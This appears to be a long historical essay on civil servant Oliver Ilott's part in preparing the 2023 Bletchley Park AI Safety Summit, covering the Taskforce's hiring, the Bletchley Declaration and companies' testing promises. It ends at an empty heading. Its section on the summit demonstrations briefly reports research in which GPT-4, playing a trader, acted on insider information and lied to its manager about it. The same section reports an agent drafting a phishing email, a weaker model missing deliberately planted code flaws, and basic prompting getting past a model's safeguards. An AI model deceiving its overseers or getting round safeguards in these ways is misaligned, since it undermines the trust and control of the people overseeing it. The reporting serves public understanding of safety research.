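# Oliver Ilott's role in preparing the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

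## Ilott's post and the people who prepared the summit

Oliver (Ollie) Ilott is a British civil servant who directed the Frontier AI Taskforce in the weeks before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The Taskforce was a team in the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that evaluated the risks of frontier AI. Before the summit, the Government Office for Science defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones then in existence (GO-Science, 2023). In October 2023 these were mostly very large neural networks like those behind ChatGPT.

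Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised the summit in June 2023 and hosted it about five months later. The 28 countries that attended, including China and the United States, agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on the risks of frontier AI. Nine AI companies also agreed to let governments test their next models for dangerous capabilities before release. Matt Clifford, one of the two people who led the talks for Sunak, told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November that both agreements were among the main results (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

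Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, announced Ilott's appointment as its director on 7 September 2023, eight weeks before the summit, in the Taskforce's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The Taskforce later supplied the demonstrations that opened the summit's roundtables, so Ilott helped prepare the summit as the Taskforce's director. It is unclear how much more he did. No public source seems to name him as an author of the agenda or as a negotiator with governments or companies, and other people are on record as having done most of that work.

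### Before the Taskforce

Ilott was a researcher at the Institute for Government, a London think tank that studies how Whitehall works, before he joined the Civil Service. He worked on Brexit from 2017 to 2020, according to his official UK government biography, *Ollie Ilott*. Hogarth adds that Ilott led teams involved in the negotiations and in passing the legislation. In the first year of the pandemic he ran the COVID strategy team at the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the others. His next known post was Deputy Principal Private Secretary at 10 Downing Street, in charge of the domestic affairs team.

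A minister's private office consists of the civil servants who run the minister's daily business and connect the minister to departments. In Downing Street, its head is the principal private secretary, who also manages the other civil servants there, according to the Institute for Government's guide for new ministers, *Working with Number 10* (2023). Elizabeth Perelman held the post throughout Sunak's premiership, as Markson noted in *Cabinet Office DG Elizabeth Perelman takes job running ex-PM's office* (2025).

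A deputy mostly handles other people's decisions. Eastern Eye's *Kunal Patel*, a profile of another holder of the title, describes the process. When a department brings a proposal to No 10, the deputy and his colleagues check whether it is ready, reconcile conflicting advice, and make sure the Prime Minister has what he needs to decide. The private office then tracks whether departments carry out the decision. The post is also influential because it sits just below the principal private secretary. The Institute for Government advises ministers to find out exactly who is behind a request from "Number 10", because the principal private secretary speaks with the Prime Minister's authority, while a request from a civil servant in the policy unit can often wait.

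Some short biographies of Ilott are less precise. The AI Standards Hub's *Ollie Ilott* says he "ran" the Prime Minister's private office and was a Brexit negotiator. The first claim is wrong for at least the Sunak years, when Perelman ran the office. The second goes slightly further than Hogarth's wording.

The dates of Ilott's time in Downing Street do not seem to be public, but he started after his COVID work and left by 7 September 2023. Boris Johnson, Liz Truss and Sunak all held office during that period, and the official biography refers only to "the Prime Minister". Patel has worked in the private office since August 2023, which would fit Ilott handing over to him that month, but no source connects the two men, and No 10 may have more than one deputy at a time.

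It is similarly unclear what he did there about AI. If Ilott was already running the domestic team when Sunak promised the summit in June, he may well have seen papers on it, but that is a guess. No account of him working on the summit in Downing Street has come to light, and his official biography does not mention the summit. Ilott did not claim a part in it when he looked back a year later in *Our First Year*, where he and Leung recalled the gathering of world leaders only as background to the work that followed.

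Oliver Jones was private secretary to two prime ministers, a job that included work on the Bletchley summit, according to the OECD's *Oliver Jones*. He is easily mistaken for Ilott because they share a first name, both served in No 10, and both went on to AI posts at DSIT. If anything, Jones's biography weakens the guess about Ilott's desk, since it shows that another Downing Street official was handling at least some of the summit's business.

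### Who held which job

On 10 August 2023, less than three months before the summit, outsiders could not tell who in the government was in charge of it. *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), a client note from the law firm Akin Gump, listed this as an open question. In practice, Downing Street, DSIT and the Taskforce each did part of the work.

Two ministers stood at the top. Sunak had promised the summit, and on its second day he chaired the session on model testing, for companies and like-minded countries only. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary and so the head of DSIT, chaired a parallel session for ministers from all 28 countries. She had also launched the formal round of consultation in early September, a week after hosting civil society groups. (Chloe Smith was Technology Secretary in May and June, which is why her name appears on the earliest announcements.)

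Clifford and Jonathan Black were the Prime Minister's Representatives, or "sherpas", the diplomatic slang for people who prepare and negotiate a summit on a leader's behalf. Clifford was chief executive of Entrepreneur First, which backs people founding technology companies, and chaired ARIA, a government research agency. Black was a former UK sherpa for the G7 and G20 and a former deputy national security adviser, according to the UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced*. In 2023 he was at Oxford, on leave from the Civil Service. Two weeks after appointing them, the government set the venue and gave them the task of leading "talks and negotiations", according to its *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, so Akin Gump's question has a clear answer, at least for the diplomacy.

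Henry de Zoete has a published claim to having steered the summit from Downing Street, which makes it harder to credit Ilott with that role. De Zoete was Sunak's AI adviser from 2023 to 2024. He had earlier been a political adviser to a Conservative minister, but this was a civil service post, as Trendall reported in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026). According to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, he led the UK's approach on AI, including the Bletchley summit and the creation of the institute that succeeded the Taskforce. No one else's biography includes so broad a claim. It is hard to know how much weight to give it, because people often supply their own biographies and this one has no detail on what he did as leader. The claim need not contradict the sherpas' title, since an adviser close to the Prime Minister can set a direction that others then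 negotiate.

Emran Mian, DSIT's director general for digital technologies and telecoms, was responsible for the departmental side. He ranked one grade above a director such as Ilott. Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the summit was set up by "the same officials and Ministers" who fed into the G7's work on AI. At the same hearing, Clifford praised DSIT's AI policy directorate. He thought ten weeks of dealing with the rest of the world had probably made its staff the best qualified civil servants anywhere on the international side of AI, though he admitted to "a tiny bit of bias". These policy officials, who shared a department with Ilott's team but had a different job, seem to have done much of the day-to-day organising.

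Hogarth, the chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, was a technology investor who had founded the start-up Songkick and co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. He reported to both the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. The government had backed the team with an initial £100 million and modelled it on the pandemic-era Vaccine Taskforce so that its chair could make decisions fast, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. But the Taskforce was functionally part of DSIT, whose most senior official answered for its spending under the usual Treasury controls.

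Hogarth needed someone who knew how to get things done under those rules, and he described Ilott's job as leading the Taskforce's civil servants. Yarin Gal, an Oxford machine learning researcher, led the science as research director, an appointment Hogarth announced in the same report. Hogarth also praised Ilott's "General Groves" energy. Leslie Groves was the US Army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project while physicists worked on the bomb, and the comparison fits a manager of experts better than a diplomat or policy author. Hogarth was Ilott's colleague and was writing partly to attract recruits, so his praise is better evidence of what he wanted from Ilott than of what Ilott achieved.

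Clifford formally linked the Taskforce and the sherpas as vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board, so on paper he was the person who carried information between them. Hogarth presented this as a sign of how closely the two efforts were coordinated.

### May to November 2023

The dates below come from UK government announcements, from *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) to the Taskforce's second progress report (Hogarth, 2023). The entries for Ilott before September are inferences from Hogarth's remark that Ilott came from Downing Street.

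| Date in 2023 | Event | Where Ilott was working |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Sunak and Smith meet the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Probably Downing Street |
| June | Sunak promises the summit; the government names Hogarth as Taskforce chair (18 June) | Probably Downing Street |
| 10 August | The government names Clifford and Black as the Prime Minister's Representatives | Downing Street, or already moving |
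| 24 August | The government announces the dates and Bletchley Park as the venue | Downing Street, or already moving |
| 4 September | The government publishes five objectives for the summit | Downing Street or the Taskforce |
| 7 September | Hogarth announces Ilott as director; the Foundation Model Taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce | The Taskforce |
| 30 October | Hogarth publishes the second progress report | The Taskforce |
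| 1–2 November | The summit takes place | The Taskforce, as it turns into a permanent institute |

By the day Hogarth announced Ilott as director, the summit already had its dates, venue and two negotiators. The UK government had published the summit's objectives three days earlier, after a first round of consultation. Ilott may have started work somewhat before the announcement, but hardly early enough to have shaped those choices from the Taskforce. If he influenced them at all, he most likely did so from the private office, the part of his career with the least public information.

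### Later posts

At the summit the government presented the AI Safety Institute (AISI) as the Taskforce's permanent successor, with Hogarth staying on as chair, according to the IET's *UK and US launch AI safety institutes*. Ilott was its founding director. He was still there when the government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and left that August to become interim director general for AI at DSIT. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, took over the institute, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By June 2026 Ilott's brief had grown to cover online harms, quantum technology, engineering biology and robotics as well as AI, and he oversaw the institute, according to London Tech Week's *Ollie Ilot* [sic].

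Ilott has headed the AI Taskforce in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet since August 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). This is a new body that did not grow out of the 2023 Taskforce, although ministers cited the Vaccine Taskforce as a model for both. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's government launched it in July 2026 to direct its AI strategy and spread the use of AI through public services, with the former chief scientific adviser Lord Vallance as chair and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as political lead. The 2023 team is now the AI Security Institute, for which the same central office was to take responsibility. The two remain separate, and in September 2026 Jade Leung, who wrote the anniversary essay with Ilott, became both vice-chair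 of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

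## Building the research team and its demonstrations

Before the summit, the Taskforce had to hire researchers who could test frontier models, and to prepare demonstrations for them to show the delegates. This part of the preparations has the clearest link to Ilott, because he directed the team that did it. The Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report contains most of what is publicly known about why he joined. Hogarth wrote in it that building a team of civil servants had mattered as much as building the technical team, and gave this as the reason for bringing Ilott in. He said Ilott had a reputation in government for recruiting and shaping "best-in-class teams". He expected Ilott's leadership of the civil servants to be critical to the Taskforce's success, and thanked Sunak for letting him leave No 10.

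This helps to explain why Hogarth compared Ilott to General Groves, who had also overseen the construction of the Pentagon. With eight weeks left, Hogarth presumably wanted someone to get the researchers what they needed and keep the work on schedule. But he gave no example of a team Ilott had built, and since Ilott was new to the job, Hogarth's remark about his leadership was a prediction.

### Hiring on government pay

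When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher. The researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his PhD in April to join the department and had three years of experience in the field.

Pay was the obvious obstacle to hiring more researchers. The best machine learning researchers could earn several million dollars a year, according to TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023). On 12 September, Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the people he wanted had offers of ten times as much to stay in the private sector (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

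Hogarth told TIME late that summer that neither budget nor competition from big technology companies had been a barrier. But on 30 October, in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report, he called recruiting leading researchers the hardest challenge the team had faced. The later statement is probably more accurate, because in the summer he was still trying to attract applicants and had reason to sound confident. Still, the Taskforce needed only a few people, and some researchers would accept a large pay cut to do this work. Jade Leung did so when she left OpenAI in October 2023, according to TIME's *Jade Leung*. Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that officials had worried about recruitment and were "pleasantly surprised" by the people who came.

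Civil service rules were the other obstacle. Recruits had to satisfy DSIT's policy on conflicts of interest, and the standard rules on officials' next jobs would apply when they left. These rules constrained recruits who might own shares in an AI company and hope to go back to one. Hogarth, who was unpaid, went through all his investments with the department's most senior official and agreed to sell some of them.

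The Taskforce's successor institute later negotiated exceptions to the usual hiring process for specialists. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates fair and open competition for government jobs, approved them in a pilot. One safeguard was to publish the more senior exceptions, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes these "Class Approvals" as a quicker route that kept the interviews. It is unclear whether anything like this was available in autumn 2023, but the Taskforce did use secondments and let academics keep their university posts. An experienced civil servant would have been most useful to Hogarth in making arrangements of this kind.

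### What the recruitment figures show

Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The table uses the figures from his first two reports and his Lords evidence, and those he gave after the summit in *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024).

| Date | Researchers | Collective years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| Early September 2023 | 10 | 50 |
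| 30 October 2023 | – | 150 |
| Early 2024 | 23 | 168 |

Total experience is a weak measure of what a team can do. One veteran professor can add more years than several able young engineers, and the total does not show how much time each person gave to the team. Gal remained an associate professor at Oxford while he was research director. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who helped plan the research programme before the summit, returned to academic work after about six months. Almost any growth also looks dramatic when the total starts at three years. Even so, going from one researcher to ten in 11 weeks was fast for a government department.

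Ilott can take little credit for those first 11 weeks. Hogarth reported the 50 years in the document that announced Ilott's appointment, and later recalled that he and Rajkumar were doing the first hiring in July. The rise from 50 to 150 years came while Ilott was director, but the second report does not mention him, and some of the new recruits may have been in talks before he arrived. The same report describes Hogarth's trip to the San Francisco Bay Area to meet companies and researchers, some of whom had been urging people they knew to join. Judging from their job titles, Hogarth and the scientists most likely attracted the recruits, while Ilott's staff got them into government. Nate Burnikell, another civil servant, was also a manager. He was the Taskforce's Head of Safety before it became the institute, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*.

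Some outsiders thought Hogarth was hiring too narrowly. At the Lords hearing, Baroness Harding told him that he seemed to be building a "single-discipline task force", and that his advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth replied that he was starting with the national security risks and would broaden the work later. He had partly done so by the end of October, when he announced that the task force had recruited Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social harms of AI.

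At the same hearing, Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told the Communications and Digital Committee that a central team of experts can bring new knowledge into an organisation quickly but struggles to spread it to everyone else. In the Taskforce, connecting the experts with everyone else was closer to Ilott's job than to the researchers'.

The Taskforce also relied heavily on outside organisations. It had 11 partners by 30 October:

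- ARC Evals (now METR), Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which studied whether humans could lose control of AI systems
- Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm
- Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and RAND, a research institute
- Faculty and Advai, two British AI companies
- the Center for AI Safety, the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenMined, three non-profits

Mian told MPs that the department had not tried to do everything in-house, and that some of these partners were themselves quite small.

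### The four demonstrations

The Taskforce prepared ten-minute demonstrations for the first day of the summit on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Two days beforehand, Hogarth predicted that they would be the most compelling presentations of frontier AI risk that any government had given. Three months later, the AI Safety Institute (2024) made the more modest claim that the aim was to show a broad audience the state of the field, and "not to present robust evaluations research". Some of the material came from partners and some from work inside government.

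Clifford told MPs about the demonstration on societal harm. He said a model gave less ambitious advice when the user gave it cues that he or she was working class. The AI Safety Institute later published what was almost certainly the same experiment. Its researchers wrote profiles of imaginary teenagers with various interests, hobbies and personalities. They then changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, which stood in for social class, and had a language model act as the teenager's friend and recommend a career.

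One of the teenagers liked French and history. If the profile gave this teenager affluent parents, the model suggested diplomat in 93% of cases and historian in only 4%. With less affluent parents, the shares were 13% for diplomat and 74% for historian. The teenager's interests had not changed, so the difference must come from the information about the parents. It is debatable whether historian is a less ambitious choice than diplomat, but the researchers were interested in advice that could affect people's future earnings. The institute picked out this single example for publication, so it does not show how large the effect was across all the profiles.

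Clifford used this demonstration to answer reports that the summit had excluded bias and other social harms. One of the four presentations was on this subject, which is good evidence that the summit had not excluded them entirely.

The demonstration on loss of control drew on work by three partners. METR had told an AI agent, a model that can plan and use tools, to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent made a plan, researched the student accurately in one instance and drafted a convincing email, but then failed to finish setting up an account to send it from. The institute concluded that agents at the time could carry out parts of such a plan but regularly got stuck.

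Apollo Research's contribution attracted more attention. Its *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes a test in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, played a stock trader at a fictional company. The researchers told the model that insider trading was illegal, then sent it messages about the company's poor results and a tip from a "colleague" about a coming merger. The model bought the stock about 70% of the time, and often denied having known about the merger when its manager asked. According to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*, members of the Taskforce presented the project at the summit, although Apollo had carried it out. Apollo warned that a single staged example does not show how often models would do this in real use.

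In the third piece of work, Redwood Research found that a weaker model missed about half of the flaws that a stronger model had deliberately put into code.

The other two demonstrations are harder to reconstruct. The institute has published findings from the misuse research done before the summit, but has not said which of them the delegates saw. In one project, Trail of Bits broke a cyber-attack into separate tasks and compared language models' performance with that of experts. It concluded that the models might help a novice with a limited number of the tasks. This conclusion rested on expert judgement, because nobody compared novices working with and without a model. In other work, researchers found that models often gave much the same information as a web search. The models could sometimes coach a user through a problem, but were wrong often enough that they might leave a novice worse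 off. With Faculty, the researchers also found that basic prompting was enough to get past a model's safeguards.

On unpredictable progress, the institute mentions only a session about possible future advances. One of its in-house results was that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. This would have suited the session well, but the institute lists it under misuse and may not have presented it.

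Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that much of the work had not gone through peer review or "the full scientific rigour" that the department wanted, and that the researchers knew this. He also claimed that it had animated all the roundtable discussions and helped "to drive the conversation". Clifford recalled that most people who watched the presentation on bias thought developers needed to deal with the problem in their next models. Both men had helped to organise the summit, so neither is an independent judge of how well the demonstrations went. The demonstrations more likely gave delegates a common starting point than changed many minds.

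Hogarth went further in 2024, writing that the effort to ground the summit in evidence, including the demonstrations, led both to the companies' agreement on testing and to the decision to make the Taskforce permanent. The demonstrations at Bletchley cannot have led to the second decision, because Sunak announced the permanent institute on 26 October, six days before the delegates saw them. The Taskforce's earlier progress may have persuaded him.

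### From Taskforce to institute

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published alongside the summit, set out the government's plans. The Taskforce's researchers became the core of the AI Safety Institute and continued their evaluations and safety research. The Taskforce's work on finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the UK's AI capabilities stayed with DSIT's policy staff. The new institute therefore had a narrower remit than the team Ilott had joined.

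Mian told MPs that the initial £100 million covered two financial years, 2023–24 and 2024–25. The government then promised to repeat the 2024–25 portion every year until the end of the decade if the institute could show it still needed the money. This annual commitment was therefore less than £100 million. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) put the institute's £100 million at around ten times the budget of its American counterpart.

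The department's paper said that the process of appointing a chief executive would begin shortly. It did not mention Ilott, who stayed on as the institute's director. His staying suggests that ministers and Hogarth were satisfied with his first eight weeks, and is somewhat better evidence of this than the praise he received before he had done the work.

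## Setting the agenda and agreeing the Bletchley Declaration

While the Taskforce hired researchers and prepared its demonstrations, the sherpas and DSIT's officials settled what the summit would discuss, whom to invite and what the countries would sign.

### Why the summit was about frontier AI

The government wanted countries to start talking before the AI models expected in 2024 came out. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the reason was the size of those models. OpenAI had finished GPT-4, which reportedly cost about $60 million to train, in the summer of 2022, and he expected the next models to have received 10 to 100 times that investment. More investment made models more capable, but even their developers could not predict what a new one would be able to do, and by default a very wide range of people would have access to it.

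This explains the hurry better than the scope, since larger models could also make bias or disinformation worse. The government justified the scope separately, in the introduction it published as part of *AI Safety Summit* (2023). It limited the main focus to misuse, for instance in biological or cyber-attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. It thought misinformation, bias and mass automation were better handled by bodies already working on them, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe.

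Some critics objected to the word "frontier". In July, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, called it an "undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. That month, four AI companies had defined frontier models as those that exceed the most advanced existing models, which would exclude every model already on the market. The government's definition included models that "match or exceed" the most advanced, so it covered GPT-4. Strait was still right that the target moves, because a model leaves the category once better ones overtake it.

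### The programme

By 16 October, when the government published the programme, the agenda had widened. On the first morning, delegates would split into four roundtables on misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of frontier AI into society. The last would cover elections, bias, crime and global inequality, much of which the introduction had left to other bodies. It is unclear whether criticism prompted the change. In the afternoon, delegates would hold four more roundtables on what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do.

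The morning's subjects match the Taskforce's four demonstrations, so the Taskforce and the summit's organisers must have coordinated at some point. Ilott had been director for more than five weeks when the programme came out. His team may have influenced the choice of subjects, or it may equally have prepared demonstrations to fit a list it was given.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records more varied conclusions from the roundtables than the event's title suggests. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the one on loss of control, which concluded that current models posed no existential risk but that nobody had enough evidence to rule it out for future ones. Her group also thought a pause in some frontier development might be suitable. Marietje Schaake of Stanford chaired the session on society, whose summary described the societal risks of existing frontier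 AI as "an existential threat to democracy", among other things.

### The invitation to China

Clifford said the organisers decided early on that the first day would be broad and would include China. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended that day, described this as "a very big call" by Sunak and presumed that Sunak had secured American consent. Martin supported the decision because he thought global rules would mean little without Beijing's signature and excluding China would not slow down its work on AI. In Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment’ or largely symbolic* (2024), John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, called China's inclusion perhaps the summit's biggest achievement.

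The guest list included the Chinese government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent. Yi Zeng, from the Academy, chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances.

On the second day, the Chinese delegation joined Donelan's session for ministers but not Sunak's session on model testing. Aaron Bell, a member of the committee, asked Clifford whether this reflected a disagreement, as some reports had implied. Clifford said it did not, and that the organisers had always planned a session for "like-minded" countries only. He said the testing under discussion was intrusive and depended on long-standing security cooperation. He added that Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve customers in each other's markets.

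The programme partly supports him. More than two weeks before the summit, it already listed a small group meeting with Sunak and a parallel meeting of Donelan's counterparts, so the organisers did not improvise the split to cover up a quarrel. But it did not list which countries would attend each meeting. Clifford's point about separate markets was also weaker in the long term because, as Bell noted, the markets might not stay separate.

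### Consulting governments and the public

In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce said that "the Taskforce and Summit teams" in DSIT had engaged with over 30 countries at ministerial or senior level since Sunak announced the summit. Ilott directed one of the two teams, so this is the strongest evidence linking him to the diplomacy, but it is still weak. The report does not separate the two teams' work or name the officials involved, and the period it covers began about three months before Hogarth announced Ilott's appointment.

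Clifford and Black led the preparation. They opened discussions with other countries and AI companies in early September, according to the government's introduction. Clifford told MPs that the British side was in touch weekly, and then daily, with the White House and the US Department of Commerce, and spent a lot of time with the European Commission. He said he had also done "a lot of work" with the Chinese government himself.

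Two later statements are too vague to add much about Ilott. The junior technology minister Paul Scully (2023) told Parliament that "Ministers and senior officials" had led the public dialogue before the summit, a group that could include Ilott but also many others. In a May 2024 progress report, the AI Security Institute wrote that "we laid the foundations for the future international governance of AI" at the summit, but "we" could mean the institute or the country.

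The government counted 24 events in the UK, held with partners such as the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK. According to the consultation summary, participants broadly agreed with the summit's list of frontier risks but also raised deepfakes, discrimination and job losses. They repeatedly raised the need for a clearer, evidence-based picture of the risks.

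These meetings probably did not change the agenda much. The four official events ran from 11 to 25 October, and two of them took place after the government had published the programme. Outsiders also had little information about the summit. On 23 October, Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) complained that the guests, exact agenda and expected outcomes were unclear, and that there was seemingly no way to find out. Earlier that month, Clifford had said there would be about 100 attendees, which meant "very tough choices about invitations", DIGIT reported. About 150 people came, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

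### What the countries signed

In *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, Donelan says that the countries had agreed the declaration's text before their delegates arrived and that the UK published it on the first morning. The roundtables and the Taskforce's demonstrations therefore cannot have shaped it.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models at least as capable as the best in existence. This is almost exactly the definition in the UK's own introduction. Clifford said the meaning of the term had been contentious before the talks, so this was a small victory for the British drafters. The Declaration also covers narrower systems whose capabilities could cause harm.

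The Bletchley Declaration describes two main groups of risk from frontier AI, intentional misuse and unintended problems of control. The countries that signed it were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier AI amplifying risks such as disinformation. They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But they also listed fairness, privacy, bias and human rights among the issues to address, and called all of these "critically important", in the declaration's preceding paragraph.

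The Bletchley Declaration says developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring its safety, including through testing and evaluations. The countries encouraged them to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but only where "context-appropriate". The Declaration sets no deadline, standard or penalty.

The countries promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in response, while recognising that national approaches might differ. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

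Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Declaration, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand was invited but joined only on 23 October 2024. None of the signatories took on a legal obligation. Clifford told MPs that the Declaration was a communiqué, not a treaty, and that the organisers had to keep it "relatively high-level". Matthew Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, referred to its "warm words", and Martin found it relatively thin on detail. Martin still thought the summit was a success, because it was more of a conference and had started a conversation that governments never had about the early internet.

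Asked where agreement had been hardest, Clifford would not discuss the negotiations themselves, but he named three questions that remained open:

- **Open-source models.** Supporters say that publishing a model in full makes it transparent and stops a few American companies from controlling the technology. Opponents say that nobody can take back a dangerous model after its release. The Declaration does not mention the subject.
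- **The breadth of "safety".** Countries disagreed about whether bias, discrimination and unequal economic effects count as safety issues. The Declaration calls them important but reserves its specific plans for frontier risks.
- **"AI takers and AI makers".** The few companies able to train the largest models were all in the US, London or China, and Clifford said that the place of poorer countries came up a lot. The Declaration supports helping developing countries build AI capacity, but does not discuss the concentration of the industry.

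### The dispute over present harms

Trade unions and civil society organisations widely called the summit a "missed opportunity", partly because it focused more on speculative future risks than on existing harms, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*.

Mian told MPs that the supposed divide between civil society groups worried about present risks and technical organisations worried about extinction was "massively oversold". He said that civil society had been an important part of the summit and that the groups on the published list did not all care about the same kind of risk. Clifford rejected the distinction between short-term and long-term risks because he expected very powerful models within a year. He also pointed to the roundtable on society.

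The guest list mostly supports Mian on attendance. It has 46 entries under "academia and civil society", including the Ada Lovelace Institute and well-known critics of the industry such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. But many of the 46 are universities, and one is ARIA, the government agency that Clifford chaired. The list includes no trade unions, although jobs were one of the public's concerns in the government's own consultation. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that 40 companies and related organisations were invited, half of them with headquarters in the US.

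Critics of the agenda had a stronger case in September than in November. The introduction did leave bias and misinformation to others, but the programme then gave societal risks one of the four morning roundtables, which was more than a token share. According to the Chair's Summary, participants at the summit pressed for action on current harms with the same energy and urgency as on frontier risks.

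Martin argued that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came and had neglected the ordinary software flaws behind everyday theft and disruption. He worried that overstating the existential risk from AI could lead them to misdirect their attention and effort in the same way. This is a stronger objection than the complaint about invitations, and Clifford's reply does not fully answer it, because even if all the risks are near, governments still have to decide how much effort to devote to each.

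### The science report and later summits

The most concrete result of the ministers' session was a plan for a "State of the Science" report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher. The report would summarise existing research on frontier AI and make no policy recommendations, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Participating countries would nominate experts to an advisory panel. Clifford hesitantly compared the idea to the UN's climate panel, the IPCC.

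Bell wondered whether a report by so many countries would be out of date as soon as it appeared. The first, interim version took a little over six months. The government published it in May 2024 and a full edition in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The interim version recorded disagreements among experts, including how fast AI would progress and how likely humanity was to lose control of it. A second full report followed on 3 February 2026, with input from over 100 specialists, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. Bengio's team had also started issuing shorter updates between editions, as AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* shows, which partly addresses Bell's concern.

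Ilott has a clearer connection to this work than to the Declaration. The institute he directed after the summit provided the report's secretariat, as Ilott and Leung noted in their anniversary essay. This was a supporting role. Clifford had told MPs that the secretariat would "physically type the report" and the panel would provide the scientific expertise.

The countries also kept their promise to meet again, but the focus on safety weakened. Clifford said South Korea and France had agreed to host on the understanding that theirs would be AI safety summits. But France called its event the AI Action Summit, and India called its 2026 event the AI Impact Summit. The British institute has had a more lasting influence. Ilott and Leung counted ten equivalents by November 2024. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Olivia Shen of the United States Studies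 Centre in Sydney said the institute had become a template for others.

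## Securing the companies' promises on model testing

The Taskforce needed a developer's permission to test a model before its release, and no British law required developers to give it. The government spent the summer and autumn of 2023 trying to turn a vague offer from three companies into terms its researchers could use.

### The promise of "early or priority access"

On 24 May 2023, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME, he surprised them by turning from AI's economic benefits to its risks, and got each of them to agree to give the government access to new models before release. In its account of the meeting that day, the UK government said that the three had discussed risks up to "existential threats" with Sunak and had agreed to work closely with the Taskforce, but it did not mention a promise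 of access. Both accounts could be true, because the government and the companies may not yet have settled the wording.

The promise became public on 12 June, when Sunak said in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that the three companies had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The wording was loose, since a company could arguably give priority access to a model that was already on sale. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

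The government did not know what the agreement meant either, and TIME reported that a small team in Downing Street was still working it out. The companies might hand over the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. They might let officials run the models on government computers secure enough for questions about nuclear secrets. Or they might only provide a link to a model on their own servers, where company staff could watch the tests.

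TIME did not name the members of this team. Ilott was probably still working in Downing Street in June, but no source places him on the team. De Zoete, as Sunak's AI adviser, is a more obvious candidate, though no source names him either.

### Model weights and logs

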